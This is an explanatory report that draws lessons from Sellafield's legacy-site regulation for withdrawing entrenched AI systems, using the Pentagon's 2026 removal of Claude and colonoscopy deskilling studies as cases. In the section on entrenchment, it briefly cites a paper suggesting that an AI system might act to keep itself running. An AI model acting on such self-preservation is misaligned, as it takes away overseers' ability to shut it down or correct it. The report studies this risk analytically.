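# Lessons from nuclear legacy-site regulation for overseeing entrenched AI systems

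## What is a nuclear legacy site, and why can its regulator not close it?

A nuclear legacy site is a place where a country's early nuclear programmes left old buildings that still hold radioactive material. Britain's largest is Sellafield, on the Cumbrian coast in north-west England, where the state set out in the 1940s to make material for nuclear weapons and later reprocessed used fuel from power stations. The site has more than 200 nuclear facilities. The National Audit Office reported to Parliament in *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) that the site accounts for 59% of Britain's radioactive waste, and that the clean-up is expected to last until 2125 and cost £136 billion.

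A legacy facility is an old nuclear building that falls below modern standards and still holds hazardous material. Ordering a plant to stop work removes the danger when the work itself is the cause, but in a legacy facility the danger comes from the material already inside. A stop order would leave that material in a structure that grows weaker every year. Only removing the material solves the problem. Removal takes decades and increases the risk for a while, because workers have to cut into decaying buildings and disturb what they hold. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety and security regulator, has had to work within these limits at Sellafield. Its experience is relevant to the newer problem of overseeing AI systems that people have come to depend on.

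### The four ponds and silos

The problem centres on two ponds and two silos. Used fuel comes out of a reactor hot and intensely radioactive. Operators kept it under water in a pond for some months, then stripped off its metal cladding, sent the fuel for chemical reprocessing and tipped the cladding into a silo.

The Pile Fuel Storage Pond is the oldest of the four. Sellafield Ltd (2026), which runs the site, dates its construction to 1947–49. The pond took fuel from the Windscale Piles, the first reactors at Sellafield. A fire closed the Piles in 1957, but the pond continued to receive fuel and other irradiated objects from elsewhere until the early 1970s, leaving a mixture of ageing fuel, scrap and sludge under 16,000 cubic metres of water. Its clean-up is also the furthest along. Most of the fuel was out by March 2016, and Sellafield Ltd's *The Pile Fuel Storage Pond* reports that over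 76% of the radioactivity has been removed so far.

Cladding from the same reactors went into the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, an early-1950s concrete block 18 metres high with six tall compartments. Its designers borrowed the idea from grain silos but included no way to get the waste out. Sellafield Ltd's *The Pile Fuel Cladding Silo* likens it to a "locked vault". Workers tipped waste in through the roof, routinely until 1964 and occasionally until 1972, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Pile Fuel Cladding Silo*. About 3,200 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, the grade below the most radioactive, then stayed there for half a century. To reach it, engineers had to fix 12-tonne steel doors to the building and cut a hole in each compartment. The first waste came out in 2023.

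The First Generation Magnox Storage Pond was built in the 1950s to hold fuel from Britain's first nuclear power stations, which was clad in a magnesium alloy called Magnox. Fuel was supposed to stay about 90 days. According to Sellafield Ltd's *What is the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond?* (2026), the reprocessing plant shut down for a long period in 1974, and the fuel had to wait in the pond. The fuel corroded, sludge formed, radiation levels rose, and workers found it harder to see under water. In 1976 operators lowered in containers of zeolite, a mineral that soaks up radioactive caesium, and those containers are now part of the waste. The last fuel arrived in 1992, and emptying the pond should take until sometime in the 2040s.

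ONR considers the fourth building, the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, the most hazardous on the site. It dates from the 1960s, with three later extensions, and holds roughly 10,000 tonnes of waste in 22 compartments, each about 15 metres deep. "Swarf" is the stripped Magnox cladding. It is mostly magnesium, which catches fire easily, so operators keep it under water. But magnesium reacts with water to give off hydrogen, which also burns, so they have to ventilate the building for as long as the swarf is there. British Nuclear Group, which used to manage the silo, noted in *Cleanup Progress on High Hazard Legacy Facilities at Sellafield* that much of the swarf had corroded to sludge "by intent". The water has turned into a radioactive liquor, and some of it is leaking into the ground. Sellafield Ltd's *What is the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo?* describes a building made "with filling in mind, not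 emptying". The waste has to come out through the same openings at the top that it went in by, using 400-tonne machines that work much like a fairground grabber.

In *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, a paper from inside ONR, McFadden (2020) attributes the lack of planning for removal to the rush to develop nuclear capability. That explanation fits the silos, which began as dumps, better than the Magnox pond, which began as a short stop for fuel. At its busiest, hundreds of fuel elements left the pond each day. When the route onward was blocked, fuel stayed too long and fell apart, which the designers had not provided for.

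### Who answers for the site

Separate state bodies own, fund and regulate Sellafield. Sellafield Ltd is the licensee, the company legally responsible for safety. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body set up in 2005, has owned the company since 2016. It sets the strategy for all its sites and divides the money among them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero pays the NDA's grant and approves its strategy, while the Treasury agrees the overall settlement. ONR, an independent statutory body since 2014, regulates nuclear safety and security, and the Environment Agency issues the environmental permits.

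ONR's main instrument is the nuclear site licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or run a reactor or similar plant without one, and only a corporate body can hold it. Each licence carries 36 standard conditions, and breaching one is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine and possibly prison. The conditions mostly set goals and leave the method to the company, which must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training or maintenance, then produce evidence that the arrangements work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield inspection ID 52975* (2025) reports that in November 2024 inspectors checked the sludge-removal system at the Magnox pond against six conditions, including those on leakage and operating rules, and rated every one green.

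A licensee cannot end its duties by closing its site. The policy of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), set out in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), is to hold the company responsible until the most exposed person's annual risk of death from the radioactivity left on the site is below one in a million.

For any activity that could affect nuclear safety, the licensee also has to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity or system is safe enough in a stated setting. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then look for weaknesses in it. They spent many months on the case for emptying the swarf silo before they let Sellafield Ltd begin, according to ONR's *A landmark moment in the clean up of Sellafield* (2022). ONR wants several independent lines of argument, so that the case does not depend on any one of them.

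On paper, at least, a licensee such as Sellafield's cannot put off decommissioning a building without a safety case for the delay. It has to show that the building will stay safe in the meantime and that, before the current safety case expires, it can either extend that case safely or move the material to another store with an adequate case of its own.

### How a risk can be intolerable and still last for decades

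Nuclear regulators distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is the probability that it does so in a given situation. The waste in the swarf silo is a hazard. In 2012, engineers built a tower to brace the silo against earthquakes, which lowered the risk but left the hazard unchanged because the same waste was still inside.

British law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the nuclear industry usually renders as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The test weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that it would take to avert it. The two sides do not start level. A licensee may decline a safety measure only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In symbols, it must act unless

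C > D × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the risk it removes, and D is the disproportion factor. ONR has no formula for D and judges case by case, but for high risks it takes 10 as a starting point, a figure from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. On that footing, a measure that brings £1 million of safety benefit has to go ahead unless it costs more than £10 million. The licensee cannot get out of it by pleading poverty, since ONR does not accept affordability alone as an argument. Age does make a difference. Inspectors measure an old building against the standard for a new one and then ask which of the gaps it is reasonable to close, so an old facility can satisfy the law at a higher level of risk than a new one.

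Alongside this legal test, ONR uses a policy called the "tolerability of risk", which sorts risks into three bands. For an individual, on or off the site, the top band starts at a yearly risk of death from accidents of 1 in 10,000, and the bottom band lies below 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, the corresponding thresholds are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and ONR rarely seeks to reduce them further. Risks in the middle band are "tolerable", which means that people live with them to gain some benefit, provided the licensee keeps reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR calls the top band "unacceptable" and the NDA calls it "intolerable"; both mean that only exceptional circumstances could justify the risk.

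Classing a risk as "intolerable" sets no legal deadline for reducing it. ONR states that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable, although workers' radiation doses do have legal limits. Inspectors use the bands to decide where to focus their attention, while the licensee's legal duty is to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A building can therefore lawfully stay in the top band if the licensee can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk further in the short term. ONR also requires a clear plan to bring the risk down in the shortest reasonably practicable time. For most plants, ONR would consider a shutdown at this point, but it concedes that a shutdown would not reduce the risk at some stores with a large hazard.

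Three of the four ponds and silos are in this position, all except the Pile Fuel Storage Pond. The NDA's rule for such cases is that risk overrides every other factor in its decisions, so buildings with this label come first for money and attention. Yet after repeated delays, the agreed dates for emptying the three buildings are 2036, 2045 and 2059.

What is reasonably practicable this year depends on the machines, stores and trained people available, which depend on how well everyone did over the previous twenty years. An operator that has fallen behind has fewer practicable options, so it can find it easier to show that it is doing all it can. ONR's demand for a long-term plan is the main guard against this, and how well it works depends on the quality of the plan.

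### Two reasons why closure fails

The cladding silo took its last waste in 1972 and the swarf silo in June 2000. Closing them to new waste stopped the hazard from growing but did not reduce the hazard already there. The only operations still running in the swarf silo are ventilation, treatment of the liquor, and the work that is finally lifting the waste out. A general order to stop would halt these operations and leave the building more dangerous than before. ONR can forbid a particular unsafe job inside the silo, but a prohibition would not remove the waste.

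The danger also grows while people decide what to do. McFadden draws the risk of doing nothing as a line that rises as the structure ages and eventually crosses into the intolerable region, though he adds that the boundary is a matter of judgement and less sharp than the drawing suggests. ONR says the possible remedies become fewer and more complicated as a building decays.

Closure fails for a different reason at Sellafield's analytical laboratory. The laboratory could be shut down, but the rest of the site cannot work safely without its test results. Its staff test samples to find out the physical, chemical and radioactive properties of waste. Sellafield Ltd needs the results to store plutonium safely, and without them it could not take waste out of the intolerable buildings. The laboratory is over 70 years old, below modern construction standards and, in the National Audit Office's account,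 in extremely poor and worsening condition. Closing it would halt the work that makes the silos safer, even though its condition alone seems to justify closure.

Sellafield Ltd knew this and tried to replace the old laboratory. In 2016 it chose to convert a second laboratory on the site, which was already more than 25 years old, for an estimated £486 million to £1 billion. By 2021 the project was in serious trouble because both buildings were in much worse condition than expected. By late 2023 the company recognised that it had no coherent plan for the service. It paused the project in early 2024, after spending about £265 million. By then the estimate for finishing had reached £1.5 billion to £1.8 billion. A new plant for repackaging plutonium needs tests that the old laboratory cannot perform. The plant was due to start commissioning in 2028, but the converted building could not have supplied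 those tests before November 2033.

The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, found in June 2025 that Sellafield Ltd had not understood the condition of its laboratories, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*. The company has since given Cavendish Nuclear an eight-year contract, worth about £113 million, to test samples of very low radioactivity, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Analysis of Very Low Active and Environmental Samples* (2026). Waste from the silos is far more radioactive than these samples.

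In this second case, leaving the building open does not solve the problem either. The National Audit Office describes the failure of the analytical service as the biggest single risk to Sellafield's operations and reports that it is "very likely" to happen. The laboratory may stop working without anyone ordering it closed, and the people who rely on it would have no warning.

The remedies also differ. A silo becomes safe when the waste is out, whereas the laboratory needs a working substitute, after which closing it would be routine. Under ONR's guidance, where a facility performs a safety function that nothing else can perform, the licensee's periodic review should work out how long the facility will last and how long a replacement would take to design, build and bring into use. Such planning is possible. For example, the plant that has cleaned Sellafield's radioactive water since 1985 is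 also wearing out, and in 2021 Sellafield Ltd won approval for a replacement at about £1 billion. In mid-2024 that project was roughly half finished and still on schedule for January 2031.

An AI system can be switched off, but if a hospital or a government office depends on it and could not replace it in time, withdrawing it may do more harm than the fault that made it unsafe. The regulator's position would then be closer to the one it faces with the silo than with the laboratory. When does a deployed system reach that point, and what could anyone do beforehand to keep withdrawal possible?

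## When does a deployed AI system become hard to withdraw?

An AI system is entrenched when withdrawing it would do serious harm because its users lack a workable substitute. A unique image generator is not entrenched if losing it would harm nobody, and neither is a system that does vital work if a rival could replace it within a week. Withdrawing Sellafield's analytical laboratory would do serious harm, and its users have no workable substitute. Most entrenched AI systems would resemble the laboratory, so it is a better guide to them than the silos are.

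How entrenched an AI system is depends on how it is used. A regulator could easily withdraw a model from an office that uses it to write newsletters, but would find it harder to withdraw the same model from an office that uses it to help decide which patients need a doctor first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) similarly argues that a technology becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part at all, and cannot replace it without significant disruption. Entrenchment is a narrower category, since such disruption often means only added expense.

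An AI system is entrenched when stopping it causes problems afterwards, even if it shuts down on command. Popularity alone doesn't make a system entrenched. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom could move to a competitor in an afternoon. An entrenched system also need not be technically hard to switch off, as some systems are because copies run on many machines with different owners. Nor does it have to resist being stopped, though some systems might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that staying in operation can help a system complete its task, so it might act to keep running without any hostility to people, depending on the system and its constraints.

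An off switch does little to make an AI system easier to withdraw when people depend on it. The EU's AI Act requires systems to have a means of safe deactivation, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call the rule's practical effectiveness debatable. Even a switch that worked perfectly would leave a hospital without a tool it relies on. Sienicki and Sienicki address this dependence more directly when they write that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of control, because people may keep real decision rights and options for replacing the system.

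### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 learning how hard it can be to withdraw a deployed AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The military used it there mainly to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

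The two sides then disagreed over their contract. Anthropic wanted it to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology but, in the same announcement, allowed a six-month phase-out. The two instructions were hard to reconcile, and the phase-out was the realistic one.

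At that point the military had no other approved model to switch to on its classified systems, although OpenAI, Google and xAI all had capable models on the market. The Pentagon itself decided which models to approve. A senior official had conceded that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Another told Fortune (2026) that Pentagon leaders were alarmed when they realised how much they depended on one supplier.

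The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent out the detailed order on 6 March, giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that they were reserved for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The burden of proof was on the unit using the product, which had to show that the activity was critical to its mission and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for containing the risk. The first two conditions come close to a working definition of entrenchment.

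The Pentagon could replace Claude itself in minutes, but retraining people would take far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) described other obstacles. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows in Maven, so it would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff had gone back to doing such searches by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace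 Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Contracts can make organizations dependent on an AI system without their knowledge. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report back by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. But software companies subcontract to one another and build on one another's services, so a firm may not know that an application it pays for sends queries to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex.

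Meanwhile the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September under the March memo, then to 29 September when Davies reissued the memo in April and restarted the 180 days. Some of the delay had little to do with technology. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Some staff were also delaying because they preferred Claude or expected the two sides to settle, and the courts gave them some grounds for waiting. A federal judge in California found the designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" unlawful in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

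By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said Maven had moved months before. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report of 5 October that use had ended, and that it ended late because Claude was used in several different systems. The withdrawal took a little over seven months. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television the following weekend that the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

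This is decent evidence that a large institution can replace a deeply integrated model faster than its contractors expect. It is weaker evidence that nothing suffered, because Michael was defending his own department's decision and Palantir's business benefits from customers being able to switch models. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The choice of model probably explains less of that gap than the department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where the official could not build agents or connect the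 AI to an inbox. Having so few connections makes a tool easy to replace, but it also limits how much time the tool saves.

Others switched much faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that within about a week of the ban, ten defence companies backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had pulled back from Claude for defence work and were replacing it. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But deciding not to use a model is much simpler than removing it from an operation already under way.

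Claude was very probably entrenched in live operations on classified networks in March 2026, because the country was at war, staff relied on the system, and no other model had clearance. By October it was no longer entrenched, because the department had cleared several models. Michael has since said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

### Can people still do the work themselves?

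At the Pentagon, one model replaced another. In a clinic, the fallback is more likely to be a doctor, who can only fill in if they can still do the job without AI.

The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

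Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the centres used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study in detail.

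If exposure to the software caused that drop, patients whose doctors lose it could be worse off than if the clinic had never bought it. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was running, which is one possible mechanism. But the study that measured the drop was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou notes that it did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests workload as another explanation, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

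A Norwegian trial is more relevant to withdrawal because it also tracked doctors after the software was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory result.

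| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before first using it. Of the 13 doctors, six found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more, and two found about the same number, which looks a lot like chance.

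Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. Their trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors in training improve with time anyway, which could hide a decline. An average over the whole phase might also hide poor performance in the first few weeks, the period a regulator would worry about after an abrupt withdrawal.

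Other evidence suggests no lasting damage. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software scored better on quality measures when they later worked alone. Zhou also describes a three-month trial at her own institution, where doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it. The unit stopped using the software, and withdrawing it was an ordinary purchasing decision.

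These studies cover one narrow skill over a few months or years. The doctors also kept practising that skill, because they still had to look at the screen themselves while the software ran. People get much less practice when a system does the whole task, so the colonoscopy findings are little reassurance about such systems.

### Attachment, and weights that nobody can recall

Users' attachment to a model can also make it hard to withdraw, as OpenAI found in August 2025. When it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was more capable on most tests, many users protested. Some had come to treat GPT-4o, which had a noticeably warm manner, as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

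Users' attachment therefore delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months. It is harder to say whether the model was entrenched. Most of its users had a workable substitute, even if they disliked it. But for someone who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, a model that behaved differently may not have been a substitute, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. The protests showed how strongly people felt, but they were a poor guide to how many people would be harmed, which is what a regulator would need to know.

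OpenAI could at least retire GPT-4o, because it ran the model on its own computers. A supplier can no longer do this once it has released a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run it, because people download, copy and alter them. The supplier can delete the original files, and a regulator can forbid a particular hospital to run the model, but nobody can find and erase every copy.

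For open models, the silos are the better comparison. Banning further downloads of a dangerous model would be like closing the silos to new waste, because every existing copy would remain. The silos are easier to deal with in one respect, since their waste is all in one known place and engineers can eventually remove it.

A model that nobody can recall is not necessarily entrenched, because people may not need it. Open weights can even reduce a deployer's dependence on its supplier, because the supplier cannot cut off a model that the deployer runs itself. According to Stan, the Pentagon's replacements for Claude include open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But releasing the weights can also prevent a regulator from withdrawing the model.

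### A test a regulator could apply

To judge whether a system is entrenched, a regulator could ask the organisation using it what would fail if the system were withdrawn, how soon, who would be harmed, what the fallback is, and when anyone last tried that fallback. The answers would differ greatly between two hypothetical systems, a drafting assistant in a council office and a tool that ranks patients by urgency in a busy emergency department.

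| | Drafting assistant | Hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| What fails? | Staff write letters more slowly | Nurses lose the ranking that tells them whom to treat first |
| How soon? | Over days, as a backlog builds | Within minutes or hours |
| Who is harmed? | Residents who wait longer for a reply | Patients whose urgent condition goes unnoticed |
| What is the fallback? | Another assistant, or a keyboard | Nurses ranking patients with a written protocol |
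| When did anyone last try it? | Last month, when the service was down | Not since the tool arrived |

Timing matters most. Let R be the time it takes to get a workable substitute running, H the time users can manage with neither the system nor a substitute before serious harm begins, and N the notice they receive. The withdrawal is safe if

N + H ≥ R

A use of an AI system is entrenched when R, the time needed to switch to an alternative, is longer than H, the time its users can cope without one. Notice, N, can make up the difference. Suppose the emergency department could cope for two hours without any ranking, but would need three weeks to retrain its nurses and change the rota. It could give up the tool safely with a month's notice, but not if the regulator found a dangerous fault and wanted the tool off tonight. At the Pentagon, N was six months and R turned out to be about seven, so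 the deadline had to move. If Anthropic had cut off its service on the first day, the Pentagon would have had only H to switch, and H may be short in a war.

By the same arithmetic, entrenchment depends little on the tool itself. If a hospital's nurses rank patients by hand for one shift a month, the hospital already has a working fallback, so R is close to zero and the triage tool is not entrenched, however important it is. The drafting assistant could become entrenched if the council cut its writing staff from ten to three and the letters were benefit decisions with legal deadlines. A backlog of a few days could then leave people without rent money.

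The fallback can be worse than the system it replaces, and it fails the test only if it leaves people open to serious harm. A review of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou, found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with detection software and 36.7% without it. Withdrawing the software would mean finding adenomas in fewer patients, but the examination would still be worth having.

Most of the answers would have to come from the organisation that uses the system, which is a weakness. It may not know the answers, as with the contractors who could not tell where Claude was running, or it may have a motive to exaggerate, since staff who like a tool tend to say that nothing else will do. The date of the last trial without the system is harder to misstate than an opinion about alternatives. If there has never been one, a regulator could reasonably treat that as a warning sign by itself and ask for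 a planned switch-off on a quiet day.

### Which uses are entrenched now?

Few uses of a *particular* model seem hard to withdraw. Suppliers routinely retire old models, and most retirements cause far less fuss than GPT-4o's did. The clearest recent case of entrenchment is Claude's position on classified networks, which ended within the year. On present evidence, detection software for colonoscopy is not entrenched.

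AI in general may be harder to withdraw than any one model. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so we can learn little from that about what would happen if it had to stop using all of them, for example because they turned out to share a flaw. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI now does it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. He has a product to sell, but Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, similarly told CBS News that the military works through roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing what used to take days of analysis. If the 50 planners have moved to other jobs, R is the time it takes to find and retrain them, and a second AI supplier does not shorten it. The military could always work more slowly, and people will disagree about whether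 that counts as serious harm. Still, this is probably the closest thing to an entrenched use of AI today, even though no single company's model is entrenched.

Society-wide dependence on AI is still a forecast. Herrera offers a framework for thinking about AI as infrastructure but describes its propositions as conceptual and not empirically validated. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how extensive delegation might gradually erode people's ability to take back decisions, and they insist that each step in this process needs its own evidence. They also note that failures may no longer be isolated if essential institutions come to depend on shared models. A hospital that keeps a second supplier as a fallback would then be less safe than it thinks, because both products might run on the same model.

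## What can a nuclear regulator compel when closure is not an option?

When closing a building would make it more dangerous, a regulator has to rely on its other powers. ONR's range from informal advice to criminal prosecution. Most exist to stop a company doing something dangerous or to make it repair a particular fault. At the legacy silos, ONR needs the company to finish a difficult engineering job sooner, which is much harder to order.

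The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo is a good test of each power because it is leaking. According to the National Audit Office, it leaks about 2,100 litres of contaminated water every day and could continue to do so until at least the late 2040s.

### From advice to a shutdown order

Inspectors usually start with advice, which a company is free to ignore. If they find a shortfall, they can rate it amber, which means ONR will seek improvements. They can also log it as a "regulatory issue" that stays open until they are satisfied. For something more serious, ONR sends an enforcement letter that sets out where the company has fallen short and what it should do. The letter is not itself a legal order, but ONR could follow it with one.

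The regulator's formal interventions are mostly letters. In the six months to March 2026, ONR issued four enforcement letters, two permissions for work to go ahead and no enforcement notices at Sellafield (ONR, 2026). One letter followed four amber ratings in three years for the maintenance of safety equipment. Another concerned repeated shortages of the minimum staff needed for safety, and how these might add up in an emergency. The company took five months to reply to the staffing letter. It accepted the concern and set up a steering group, and ONR promised further oversight. A letter about a leaking silo can similarly lead to a plan and many meetings.

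ONR can also raise a site's "regulatory attention level" from routine to enhanced or significantly enhanced, which brings more inspections and more contact with senior managers but doesn't change the company's legal duties. In 2024/25, ONR put Sellafield's decrepit analytical laboratory on the highest level. The company has since repaired the roof and ventilation and replaced the main electrical distribution board, and ONR expects the laboratory to return to routine attention in 2027 if progress continues. The three intolerable buildings were still on the highest level at the end of March 2026, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Closer attention seems to lead to faster results when a site needs ordinary repairs than when it needs machines that have never been built before.

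An improvement notice is a legal order to put right a breach by a given date, and ignoring it is a crime. It suits faults that the company knows how to fix. For example, ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 54040* (2026) reports that, after formal enforcement over fire safety at the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond in 2023, an inspector was satisfied that Sellafield Ltd understood the causes and had learned from them. At the swarf silo, a notice could require better monitoring of the leak, but ordering the company to stop the leak by a set date would achieve little because nobody has a safe way to do it.

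A prohibition notice forbids an activity that risks serious personal injury, with immediate effect if necessary. ONR could use one to stop an unsafe crane lift at the silo, but not to stop water seeping through concrete, because the seepage is not an activity that anyone is carrying out.

The site licence also lets ONR set a "hold point", a stage the company may not pass without permission. For example, Sellafield Ltd needs ONR's agreement before it installs safety-significant equipment in its new plutonium plant, so ONR can influence the project while there is still time to change it. Hold points are good for preventing bad work but much less useful for speeding up good work, because refusing permission for a machine that empties the silo leaves the waste where it is.

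ONR can issue a "specification" that requires the company to submit part of its internal arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved them, the company cannot change them on its own. Much of this is paperwork, and ONR has withdrawn 98 specifications from former Magnox power stations, saying the withdrawals saved both sides time and money. But ONR's control over Sellafield's clean-up dates is also based on a specification.

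ONR's most drastic order is a direction under Licence Condition 31 to shut down any plant, operation or process within a set period. The licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart it. This is a powerful threat against a reactor that earns money by running, but the swarf silo earns nothing, and a shutdown would stop the ventilation and the removal of waste. Under Condition 35, ONR can also direct a licensee to begin or halt the decommissioning of a plant. An order to begin would add nothing at the silo, because Sellafield Ltd started emptying it in 2022.

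ONR could in principle revoke the licence, but the former licensee would stay responsible for the material and someone would still have to run the site, so the remaining option is prosecution.

### Sixty-five minutes of spending

ONR told Sellafield Ltd in 2021 that it was worried about the company's cyber security, and later prosecuted it for three offences committed between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty in June 2024, and a court fined it £332,500. Sellafield spent £2.7 billion in 2023–24, so the fine can be expressed in minutes of spending:

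£2.7 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ £5,137 a minute

£332,500 ÷ £5,137 ≈ 65 minutes

Because the NDA owns Sellafield Ltd, the fine largely moved money within the state, and no private shareholder lost anything. In 2022–23, the company had overpaid staff bonuses by £2.1 million, more than six times the fine, after managers counted one missed target as met and left out another. The Treasury agreed that the company did not have to seek repayment.

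Fines were also small in another recent case. *Firms fined after radioactive spill at nuclear site* (Phillips and Horsburgh, 2026) reports that a container weighing at least 11 tonnes fell off a forklift truck at Capenhurst in Cheshire and spilled radioactive uranium oxide powder. After an ONR prosecution, a court fined the operator £50,000 and a contractor £90,000. Nobody was hurt, which an ONR official put "down to luck rather than good safety management".

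Sellafield's cyber security did improve. In November 2025, ONR assessed the company against seven agreed outcomes and lowered its attention level from significantly enhanced to enhanced, with five more outcomes to achieve over the next two years. But the company had agreed a plan with ONR in 2023, before it was convicted, so the fine cannot have prompted the plan, though the prospect of prosecution may have. Managers presumably dislike pleading guilty in public, and MPs can ask about a conviction, so the 65-minute figure probably understates the effect of prosecution.

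Unless the government topped up the budget, a fine over the silo might well also reduce the money available for emptying it.

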